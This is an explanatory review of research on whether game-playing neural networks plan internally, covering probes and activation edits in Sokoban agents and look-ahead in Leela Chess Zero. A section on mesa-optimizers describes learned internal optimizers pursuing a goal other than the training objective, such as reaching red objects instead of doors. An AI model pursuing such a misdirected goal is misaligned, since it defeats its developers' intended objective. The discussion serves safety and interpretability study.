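# Evidence of Learned Internal Planning in Game-Playing Neural Networks

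## What would count as planning inside a neural network

The best-known game-playing programs pair a neural network with a separate search program that tries out moves before choosing one. Researchers have also trained networks that play well without one, and some of these appear to work out future moves internally, although nobody built in a procedure for doing so. The strongest cases come from chess and from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

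A neural network takes an input, such as a game position, and passes it through layers of arithmetic to produce an output, such as a probability for each legal move. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The weights are the numbers that govern the arithmetic. Training adjusts them, and after training they stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular position. Whether the network is planning depends on what the activations represent and what the weights do with them, and an observer can't determine either from the moves alone.

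### Search outside the network

Planning is easy to recognize when engineers program it explicitly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program whose network takes a position and returns a probability for every move and a value, which estimates how the game will end. A separate routine, Monte Carlo tree search, does the planning. Each simulation plays out a line of moves from the current position, favoring moves that the search has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions of high value. After many simulations, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional engine with a handcrafted evaluation.

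AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to run its simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero two years later, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network takes an internal state and a hypothetical action and computes the next internal state and the reward. The tree search then runs over these predicted states, with 800 simulations per search in board games. In both programs, the loop that generates, scores and compares lines of play is written explicitly in the code.

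Without that loop, the network has to produce a move directly. A policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability to each possible move, does this in a single forward pass. The Sokoban agents known as DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) compute for slightly longer. The most studied version runs its three layers three times before each action, making nine layers of calculation in sequence. These agents are trained by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that they learn from reward alone, with no simulator of the game and no planning procedure to use when they act.

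There is some reason to suspect that a network can absorb a search. AlphaZero's training minimizes

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, v the network's value estimate, p its move probabilities, π the move probabilities that the tree search arrived at, and θ the weights. The middle term pushes the network to reach in one pass what the search found in many. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw a possible effect of this kind in MuZero, which played Atari video games well even when it chose moves by its policy network alone. They suggested that the raw policy "has learned to internalise the benefits of search".

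A network could get the benefits of search without searching, by using a large stock of heuristics, rules that pick a move from features of the present position without working out consequences. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once. It is often a good move, and a network could learn to spot it purely from the geometry of the pieces. Enough rules like that, suitably weighted, might produce strong chess. Alternatively, the network may have learned look-ahead, a procedure that follows possible moves into the future and uses the results to choose the present move. One network could use heuristics in some positions and look-ahead in others, and Jenner and colleagues claimed look-ahead only for some positions.

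### Plan, look-ahead and search

Much of the disagreement about these networks comes from the word "planning", so the definitions have to be fairly strict. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separated three notions:

1. A **plan** is a sequence of future actions.
2. A plan is **causally represented** when a simple model can read it from the network's current activations with sufficient accuracy, and when changing those activations changes the plan to match.
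3. **Search** is a way of deciding that generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

Suppose an office robot carries parcels from the mail room to twelve offices, and its memory stores one route per office. When a parcel for office 7 arrives, the robot copies "left, left, right" into a buffer and carries out one turn at a time. The buffer holds a plan, and the plan is causally represented, since an engineer can read it and can send the robot down a different corridor by editing the second turn. But the robot does not search, because it has only one route, compares it with nothing and does not estimate where it leads. If a filing cabinet blocked the corridor, the robot would drive into it. A better robot might draw up three routes from a floor plan, estimate the length of each and copy the shortest into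 its buffer, but on an ordinary day it would make the same deliveries as the first robot.

Look-ahead falls between a stored plan and a full search. It means using information about future moves to choose the present one, possibly along a single line of play. The stored-route robot lacks look-ahead because editing its third turn has no effect on its first. A chess network has it if the strength of a move it could make on its following turn affects which move it plays now. The network can do this without comparing different lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues say explicitly that they tested for look-ahead and not for such comparison.

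A third robot might have a screen that displays its coming turns, while a separate circuit controls its motors. The screen represents future moves but doesn't affect what the robot does. So there are three separate claims one could make about any network: that it represents future moves, that it uses them, and that it compares alternatives before choosing.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions in reinforcement learning required an explicit model of the environment, but this one requires only that the agent predict consequences in some way. It demands more than a causally represented plan, because the agent must also evaluate the plan, but arguably less than search. For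 example, an agent that drafts one route, detects that a wall blocks it and redraws the blocked part would meet all three conditions without ever comparing two candidate routes and picking the higher-scoring one.

### From behaviour to weights

Behaviour is the weakest evidence for planning. Guez, Mirza and colleagues, who introduced the DRC agents in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), defended it as the right test. They pointed out that a deep network might imitate a planner almost perfectly, and that it would seem odd for a definition based on inner workings to exclude it. They looked for generalization across a vast number of layouts, learning from little data, and good use of extra thinking time. To test the last, they gave the agent extra time at the start of a Sokoban level, before it committed to a strategy, and it solved considerably more levels. Success on puzzles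 larger than any in training is similar evidence, since rules fitted to small boards would not obviously carry over to larger ones.

None of this rules out heuristics. A recurrent network may need several runs to carry information from one side of the board to the other, in which case extra time would help it whether or not it used that information to plan. For this reason, Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals.

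Researchers usually start by training a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from the network's activations. They run the network on thousands of positions, record its activations, and label each record with the fact they hope to find, such as the direction in which the agent will later push a box off a given square. They then fit the probe, usually a linear model, which computes a score w·g for each possible answer from the activations g and returns the answer with the highest score. If the probe predicts the fact accurately on new positions, the activations contain it in an easily readable form. Careful researchers also fit the same probe to the raw board, or to a network with random weights, because a probe may be able to compute some future moves itself.

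A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information it detects. Early work largely assumed that it does, as Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit reads i + j perfectly, but replacing the 5 with 50 leaves the output at 9. The network therefore does not use the first unit's sum to produce its output, although the probe's result could suggest that it adds the first two numbers and then the third.

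Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a Sokoban agent to read the direction in which the agent would next leave each square, and it scored an F1 of 72 (a measure out of 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms). When they edited the activations so that the probe read a different direction, the agent's action changed to match in only 7% of cases on average. This does not prove that the network ignores the information. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a similarly weak effect when they edited the agent's movements directly. They attributed it to this part of the plan mattering only when the agent is not pushing a box.

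Editing activations is an intervention, and interventions are what turn a correlation into evidence of use. Three are common:

- **Ablation** sets a component of the network to zero to see what is lost.
- **Activation patching** replaces an activation with its value from a run on an altered input. In chess, researchers might move one pawn, record the activations for that altered position, insert a single one of them into a run on the original position and let the calculation continue. If the right move loses most of its probability, the replaced activation carried something that the output needed.
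- **Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the network towards a behaviour. Bush and colleagues took the direction w from a trained probe and added it at one square of the agent's memory, to make the agent represent a different future move there.

Studies of chess networks report the effect of patching and ablation as a change in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the move. A fall of 2 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 12%, or from 90% to about 55%. If the altered position used for patching differs too much from the original, nearly every activation changes and the result is uninformative. Jenner and colleagues therefore picked small alterations that strongly affected the network under study but hardly affected a weaker one, reasoning that shallow heuristics would mostly miss them.

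An intervention can still mislead. Zeroing a component may put the network into a state that never arose in training, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to planning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommended comparing each ablation with the removal of random components of the same size, and checking whether the effect is specific to the behaviour being studied. They also warned that steering can succeed through unintended pathways. Even a clean result shows only that the network uses a plan, not that it compared alternatives to reach it, so the stored-route robot would pass all of these tests.

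The best evidence on whether a network compares alternatives would be the procedure itself, read from the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides such reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. The 2025 Sokoban study went furthest in this direction. It identified groups of weights that extend a planned path from one square to the next, which explains how the network forms a plan as well as where it stores it. In principle, the same method should reveal a step that scores rival plans. But reverse engineering is slow and seldom complete, and the study described its own account as partial, so failing to find a comparison is weaker evidence than finding one.

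### Mesa-optimizers

Whether a trained network searches also matters for safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

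Training is an optimizer in this sense because it adjusts a network's weights to do well on a reward or loss, called the **base objective**. If the trained network also searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally, it is a **mesa-optimizer**, and that internal objective is its **mesa-objective**. Meeting this definition requires more than having a causally represented plan, and researchers dispute whether any game-playing network qualifies.

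Hubinger and colleagues offered a simple model of why training might produce one. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a budget P of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of the budget on making the network able to do an amount x of searching for itself, and divide the rest among heuristics for the N situations. Each situation then receives

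(P − f(x))/N + x.

A small increase in internal search adds 1 per unit and subtracts f′(x)/N, so it is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N. More varied environments justify building in more search. Chess seems to favour search because new positions arise constantly, whereas simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. The paper acknowledges that its model rests on questionable simplifications, and it describes pressures in both directions. Limits on computing time favour heuristics worked out in advance, which counts against search in a single forward pass. Memory that carries intermediate results from one step to the next, as in a DRC, favours search.

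Training does not guarantee that the mesa-objective will match the base objective, because it selects for good results in the training situations, and many objectives can give the same results there. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the red objects.

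A network made only of heuristics could also pursue the wrong goal in the same maze, so a misdirected goal is not by itself a sign of search. A mesa-optimizer is a particular worry because it can pursue the wrong goal competently. Its search can find good routes to red objects in mazes unlike any in its training, where fixed rules would be more likely to fail altogether.

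## The Sokoban agent: a plan that can be read and changed

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and tries to push every box onto a target square. The player can push a box one square at a time if the square beyond it is free, but can't pull it. A box in a corner therefore can't be moved, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A careless push in the first few steps can ruin a level that takes dozens more to solve, so a player who always fills the nearest target will often get stuck.

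### The game and the network

Guez and colleagues generated their levels by computer, each with four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid whose outer squares are all walls. They graded difficulty with networks they had already trained. A level counts as medium if a weak agent failed it ten times, and as hard if a much better agent did. Most of the agents described here trained on a set of 900,000 ungraded levels, which are easier overall.

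The agent gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target. It also loses a small amount on every step, to discourage wasted steps. Taufeeque and colleagues set this penalty at 0.1, while Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues set it at 0.01.

The first number in DRC(3,3) gives the layers and the second gives the runs per game step. Before those layers, an encoder converts the picture of the board into 32 numbers for each square. It does this by convolution, which applies one small set of weights at every square in turn and reads only that square and its neighbours, so the result keeps the shape of the board. The three layers that follow have memory. Each stores 32 numbers per square, called its cell state c, and sends out 32 more, h. When a layer runs, it updates them as follows:

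c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ g

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two arrays entry by entry. Further convolutions compute f, i, o and g from the encoded board, the layer's previous output and the output of the layer below. The new content is g, i controls how much of it enters the memory, f controls how much of the old memory is kept, and o controls how much the layer passes on.

A tick is one run through all three layers. At the next tick, the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer, and the network runs again on the same board with the same weights. Each layer also receives a summary of its own last output, pooled over the whole grid, which lets some information cross the board in a single tick. After the third tick, a fully connected layer of 256 units converts the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The cell states carry over to the next game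 step, so what the agent has computed about a square can persist after the agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues' version has about 1.29 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

This design gives the agent a memory laid out like the board, which made the later investigation much easier. No part of the design simulates a push or keeps a list of candidate routes.

### The behavioural case

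Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with several other networks on levels none of them had seen. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99%. An agent with a built-in procedure for simulating its own future solved 84%, and two networks whose structure imitates planning algorithms solved 56% and 57%. But a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory from one game step to the next, solved 96%, so a high score on these levels is weak evidence of how a network achieves it. The DRC's lead was larger early in training. After 20 million steps, it solved 80% and the runner-up solved 25%.

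Generalization is stronger evidence of planning. When Guez and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. For DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer that runs once per step, the gap was 33.5 points. If the larger network were memorizing levels, we would expect it to overfit more than the smaller one. DRC(3,3) also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes after training only on levels with four, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

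Guez and colleagues gave the agent up to ten extra thinking steps, in which it sees the same board repeatedly and its actions have no effect. Performance on medium levels rose by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% on their own trained copy with six thinking steps, and saw a slight decline beyond 16. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory gained nothing from the same thinking steps, so recurrence alone does not produce the benefit.

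Explicit search still solved more levels when given enough time. A larger version, DRC(9,1), solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search program that used a small DRC to suggest moves solved 94% in ten hours.

### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent with this kind of memory would store its plan square by square. They trained probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

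Their agent had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of new levels. They ran it for 3,000 episodes to train the probes and 1,000 more to test them. The smallest probe used the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. It predicted each of the four box directions from the second layer with an F1 score between 91 and 93 out of 100. It predicted the agent's own movements less well, with scores of 80 to 84 from the third layer.

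For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Given a single square, it scored zero on three of the four box directions and 31 on the other. These low scores make sense because an empty square looks the same whether or not a box will cross it later. When both probes could read a 3-by-3 patch, the raw-board scores rose to between 40 and 42, while the scores from the agent's memory barely changed. The agent therefore stores its prediction about a square mostly at that square's own position in memory, and the probe doesn't have to infer it from the surrounding walls.

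The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form routes from particular boxes to particular targets. They often form a full solution within the first few steps. They also contain mistakes, mainly in the agent's walking route between pushes, but these are usually corrected in later steps.

The arrows show where things will go, but not when. Bush and colleagues checked whether the agent also stores its actions in order, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Probes that read a whole layer at once, with 64 times as many parameters, predicted the actions of the next ten steps only slightly better than probes on the raw board. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, a causally represented plan need not be a sequence, because the probe has to give the right action when it is told which future position the agent is in. The arrows can provide that action without specifying which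 of two boxes the agent will push first.

Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same map in an agent they trained separately for about two billion steps. They tested it on hard levels, where greedy play fails, and excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their probe for box directions scored an F1 of 86.4. It correctly predicted over 90% of the box moves the agent eventually made, even 50 steps in advance. For comparison, the median solution to an ungraded level takes 30 steps.

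### Editing the map

To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built two types of level, each with a short route and a long one. In the first type, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In the second, three boxes sit beside their targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, for a total of 200 per type.

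The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the cell state on every square of the short route, at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's vector for moving along that route, and removed it once the agent had made the move. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained random probes, scaled to a similar size.

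| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits using random probes worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely from probe to probe. With only two routes available, some apparently succeeded just by disturbing the agent and so pushing it off the short one. Edits using trained probes did better at every layer, and the margin was large except for boxes at the first layer, where it was modest.

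When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks and kept only the arrow, success fell, and it fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. A good part of the 98.8% success rate therefore comes from blocking the short path. The agent seems to follow a box arrow even without the marks, whereas an arrow for its own movement mostly works when the short path is blocked.

In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues used edits to improve the agent's play. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the near box onto its target, seals the corridor and loses the level. Without thinking steps, the agent made this mistake in all 200 such levels. With thinking steps, it solved most of them. The researchers then added a single arrow at the corridor's mouth to make the agent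 represent itself walking in. With this edit and no thinking steps, the agent often pushed the near box out of the way and solved the level.

This is the clearest case of look-ahead in the Sokoban work, because editing a step that the agent will take later changes the push it makes now. The effect also depended on which layer was edited. At the second layer, the walking arrow worked well, but directly adding an arrow to push the box aside did no better than adding a random one. At the third layer, the pattern reversed. From these success rates, Bush and colleagues make the reasonable guess that the network detects conflicts between its planned moves at or just after the second layer.

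All of these levels were hand-built to offer a clean choice. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know whether edits would also work in ordinary hard levels, at any step of a plan, and they needed a more careful method. Simply adding the probe's direction p to the activations h can change them too little or too much. They instead made the smallest change that brings the probe's score p·h up to a chosen level α:

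h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

They also set the scores for the competing directions to zero. They searched for the best value of α for each probe, because the edit did nothing if α was too low and the agent behaved erratically if it was too high.

Across 24,000 test cases, editing the box arrow at a square changed the push to match 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were edits toward a disastrous push, such as jamming a box against a wall when its target lay elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also computed a best-case rate, counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end. That rate was 82.5%. Allowing three attempts is generous, so the two figures are best taken as a range. By the same best-case measure, the success rate for edits to the agent's own movement rose from an average of 7.1% to only 20.7%.

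Taufeeque and colleagues tried two more probes, one for which box the agent will push next and one for which target it will fill next. These predicted fairly well, with F1 scores of 74.2 and 54.3, but using them to edit the agent's memory changed the outcome only about 5% of the time. The memory evidently contains some information about the agent's future actions that has little effect on them. The box arrows do steer the agent, and the researchers took them to be the plan itself, with the walking route secondary.

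That ordering partly explains the gap between 7.1% and Bush and colleagues' 98.8%. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole path in levels where the agent could freely choose its route. The 7.1% figure comes from editing single squares in hard levels, where the next push largely determines where the agent must go. In a toy level with one box and two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could also determine the agent's choice with movement arrows applied only on the first step. Without this intervention, the agent walked three steps to the right, came back and went left.

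The edits rarely last. When the researchers forced a poor route for a few steps and then stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that. They suspect this is partly because they had changed only one square, while the rest of the memory still held the old plan. It also means that the network keeps recomputing its plan as it plays, rather than making it once and then carrying it out.

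### Thinking time and pacing

Because the plan was readable, researchers could examine the network during thinking steps. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and compared the arrows after each tick with what the agent later did. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the predictions became more accurate over those ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same rise in accuracy and found that the routes leading out from the boxes also grew longer.

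The corridor levels help to test whether the extra ticks only give information time to cross the board. Bush and colleagues varied the corridor length and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none for corridors of two squares, two for corridors of ten and three for corridors of fourteen. The playing area is only eight squares wide, so a fourteen-square corridor has to bend, and the nine successive convolutions in one game step are enough, in principle, to carry a signal from any square to any other. Distance across the board is therefore unlikely to explain the delay, and the length of the route explains it better. The decoded arrows are also consistent with this explanation. During the thinking steps they spread along the corridor from its far end, and the agent's first push changed once they reached the entrance.

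Thinking also makes the agent less greedy. Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. In the failed attempts, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Levels with longer optimal solutions tended to need more thinking time.

Taufeeque and colleagues' most unexpected finding was that the agent sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Each step loses 0.1 points and changes nothing on the board, so one would expect training to eliminate this behavior. The researchers called it pacing and collected 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. They explained that pacing gives the agent more time to finish its plan. A six-step circle loses 0.6 points, which is worthwhile if it prevents a push that forfeits the 10 points for finishing the level.

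The timing fits, since most cycles begin in the first five steps, before the agent has done anything irreversible. The state of the plan also fits, since the box arrows had an F1 of about 51 when a cycle began on a hard level, compared with 68 at matching moments in episodes where the agent was not pacing. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, against 0.60 otherwise. But the two distributions overlap, and an unfinished plan could in principle cause aimless wandering as easily as useful delay.

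Interventions on the agent make aimless wandering less likely as the main explanation. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle the agent was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps, in at least 60% of levels it then followed the same course as it had after walking the cycle, for 30 steps or more. So the later play depended on the extra time to compute, not on the walking.

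For the third test, the researchers trained new agents that had an extra action, standing still, and varied the penalty for using it. The lower the penalty, the more the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed roughly constant. These agents still solved 60% to 70% of medium levels. An agent that circled by accident would have no reason to switch to standing still when the penalty for it fell.

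Some circles are probably accidents, as Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge. There is also little evidence that the agent represents its own pacing. A probe for this scored an F1 of 31, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. Training may have favoured weights that make the agent delay pushing while the arrows are unsettled, which would produce pacing without the agent representing it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how far the planning part of the network generalizes beyond its training. The final fully connected layer accepts only a 10-by-10 board, but the convolutional layers can run on a board of any size. They removed the final layer and chose moves by combining the outputs of simple action probes across the board. With no further training of the convolutional layers, the agent solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. The largest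 had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. On a series of long zigzag levels, the agent solved those up to 15 by 15 but none that were larger, however long it was allowed to compute. The planning procedure therefore generalizes to larger boards, but it has a limit that a textbook search algorithm would not have.

### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read the two kinds of arrow and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. Both measures rose together. The copies that improved their arrows during thinking steps were also the ones that solved more levels when given those steps.

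Most things improve early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. The benefit of thinking did not appear long before the arrows, which would have counted heavily against the planning account. Taufeeque and colleagues followed a much longer training run of two billion steps. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the agent became better at judging when to delay, so enforced delays helped less.

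### Other networks and another game

Planning doesn't seem to require the DRC's unusual repeated ticks. DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per step, gained 5.3% on medium levels from five thinking steps. Bush and colleagues found box arrows in its sixth to eighth layers and could use them to steer the agent. DRC(1,9), which has one layer that runs nine times per step, solved fewer levels and gained only 0.8% from thinking, but it too had readable arrows that influenced its actions. In DRC(1,1), Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for box directions scored 72.3 and was noticeably worse at distant moves. That agent also paced in cycles, and thinking steps removed about 60% of them.

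The ResNet is the more important comparison because it keeps no memory between steps, so it has to compute everything in a single forward pass. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with nine blocks of layers. A probe on all the blocks together scored 84.5 for box directions, close to the DRC, and predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. As expected, the ResNet's plan did not improve from one game step to the next, but it did improve from layer to layer, at least through the early layers.

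Bush and colleagues saw a similar progression in a deeper ResNet with 24 blocks. Box arrows became more accurate until about the tenth block, and arrows for the agent's movement until about the sixteenth, as if the network first worked out where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move. Edits to the first block redirected the agent very reliably, although probes read the arrows better in later blocks. Bush and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Still, a network without recurrence can apparently form and use a plan in one pass if it has enough layers.

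The evidence that this finding extends beyond Sokoban is much weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little trace of the arrows that had worked in Sokoban, which cover the rest of the episode, but they could predict which squares the agent would step on within the next 16 steps. These squares often formed a path to a nearby power pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat. The path shifted a good deal during the game, which makes sense because the ghosts keep moving. However, the researchers chose the 16-step window by experimenting after their first attempt failed, the probes were less accurate, and they report no edits for this game. The evidence from Mini PacMan therefore supports only the claim that the agent represents some of its future moves.

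In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had a team of six AI research agents try to replicate the Sokoban findings. They gave the team Bush and colleagues' question, the game and a trained network, but withheld the paper and cut off internet access. They had divided the original findings into 11 parts beforehand. Over three attempts, the team recovered an average of 8.33 parts, or 75.8%, while the other automated research systems they tried recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. The team did best at finding readable representations of future moves and less well at using them to steer the Sokoban agent.

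This is some evidence that others can find the arrows too, but it is not a fully independent check. Chung is an author of both papers, and the language models behind the research agents came out after the original paper was published, so their training data may have included its conclusions. Even so, the research agents missed one of the paper's main claims, that the Sokoban agent builds its routes from the boxes and from the targets at the same time.

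## Leela Chess Zero: future moves in a single forward pass

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, so it normally runs its neural network many times in a tree search before each move. To test whether the network plans internally, researchers remove the search and have the network choose a move in a single forward pass. The network then has no extra computation steps and no memory of earlier calculations, so it must compute any future moves it uses within that pass.

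### One position per square

The version that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It takes the 64 squares of the board as its input sequence, as a language model takes word fragments. Each square has its own list of 768 activations, which starts as a description of what stands there and changes from layer to layer. Researchers can therefore examine or replace the activations at h4 separately from those at g6.

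Squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads. For a given position, each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, and each weight sets how much information one square receives from the other. An attention head can therefore carry information between any two squares in one step. Leela's older networks used convolution, as the Sokoban agent does, and Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out that they needed at least seven steps to carry information about a piece on h8 to a1.

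To score moves, the network computes two final lists of numbers for each square i, a source list sᵢ for moves that start there and a target list tᵢ for moves that end there. The score of a move from square i to square j is the dot product sᵢ · tⱼ. The network then discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

The score of a move thus depends only on the final activations at its starting and destination squares. If a knight move to g6 is good only because a rook can later go to h4, whatever the network has computed about h4 must reach g6 or the knight's starting square before the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores information about a future move on that move's squares, and they designed their experiments to look for it there.

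The network plays well without search but much better with it, so its internal computation does not fully replace search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, rated its policy at 2292 in a tournament among chess programs, and the same network with 400 search simulations per move at 2858. With a gap that size, the version with search would be expected to score about 96% against the policy alone. The policy alone solved 88.6% of their puzzles, and the version with search solved 99.6%.

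### Trained to match a search

Leela's policy network learned to match the output of a tree search, whereas the Sokoban agent learned from reward alone, so Leela's network is not model-free in the same sense. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and explain that each move's training target is its share of the search's visits, as in AlphaZero. For example, if 480 of 600 visits went to a knight move, its target is 80%.

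For this network, the search results came from games that an earlier model played. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a later Leela network in the same way. Their paper, *Chessformer* (2026), describes this method as distilling a search-augmented version of one model into another. In their early experiments, the student was almost equally strong whether the network inside the teacher's search was convolutional or a transformer. They concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than the kind of network it uses.

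This weakens the claim that the network learned look-ahead without being trained to do it, but doesn't refute it. The training target contains only each move's share of the search's visits, not the lines the search explored, so the network is never shown that h4 is the reason for playing g6. It also couldn't copy the search procedure directly, because it has only 15 layers in which to approximate the result of hundreds of evaluations. But the network did have to reproduce, in position after position, the results of a search that had already worked out the consequences. This encourages look-ahead much more directly than a reward for finishing a Sokoban level does.

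Jenner and colleagues say that they found look-ahead "in the wild", which is fair because nobody trained the network to demonstrate it. The stronger claim, that look-ahead can appear with no search to imitate, has to rest on the Sokoban results.

The search targets also affect how to interpret the network's output. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) explains that the search keeps visiting every move that looks reasonable at first, so its visit counts are usually spread across several moves. A network that gives 60% to one move and 30% to another may have learned to reproduce that spread without comparing two lines of play.

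Miłosz and colleagues also continued training a later Leela network by self-play, without search. In about 2,000 steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The gains came from winning moves that the network had already ranked second or third. It did not learn to choose any winning move that it had initially given a probability below about 5%. Because the network had already been trained on search results, we can't tell from this experiment whether look-ahead would have developed without that training.

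A network can also learn from a search without acquiring a general procedure. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Gomoku (a game of five in a row) and Go. For some of the networks, handwritten rules steered the search towards urgent tactical moves during training. The researchers then tested all the networks with the same short search, without the rules. In Gomoku, the networks trained with the rules found necessary defences 26.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the others. In Go, the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%. But in a separate test, an advantage of 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of pattern shrank to 1.3 on new ones. The comparison with Leela is loose, because these networks were learning the effects of tactical rules, but the results do show that success at imitating a search is poor evidence of having learned to search.

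### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple heuristics would get wrong. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. A "move" here is one turn by one player, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

They then gave the puzzles to a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters, and discarded any puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any of the first player's correct moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50% in the position where it is played. Finally, the weak network had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the reply was fairly obvious and the third move predictable. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

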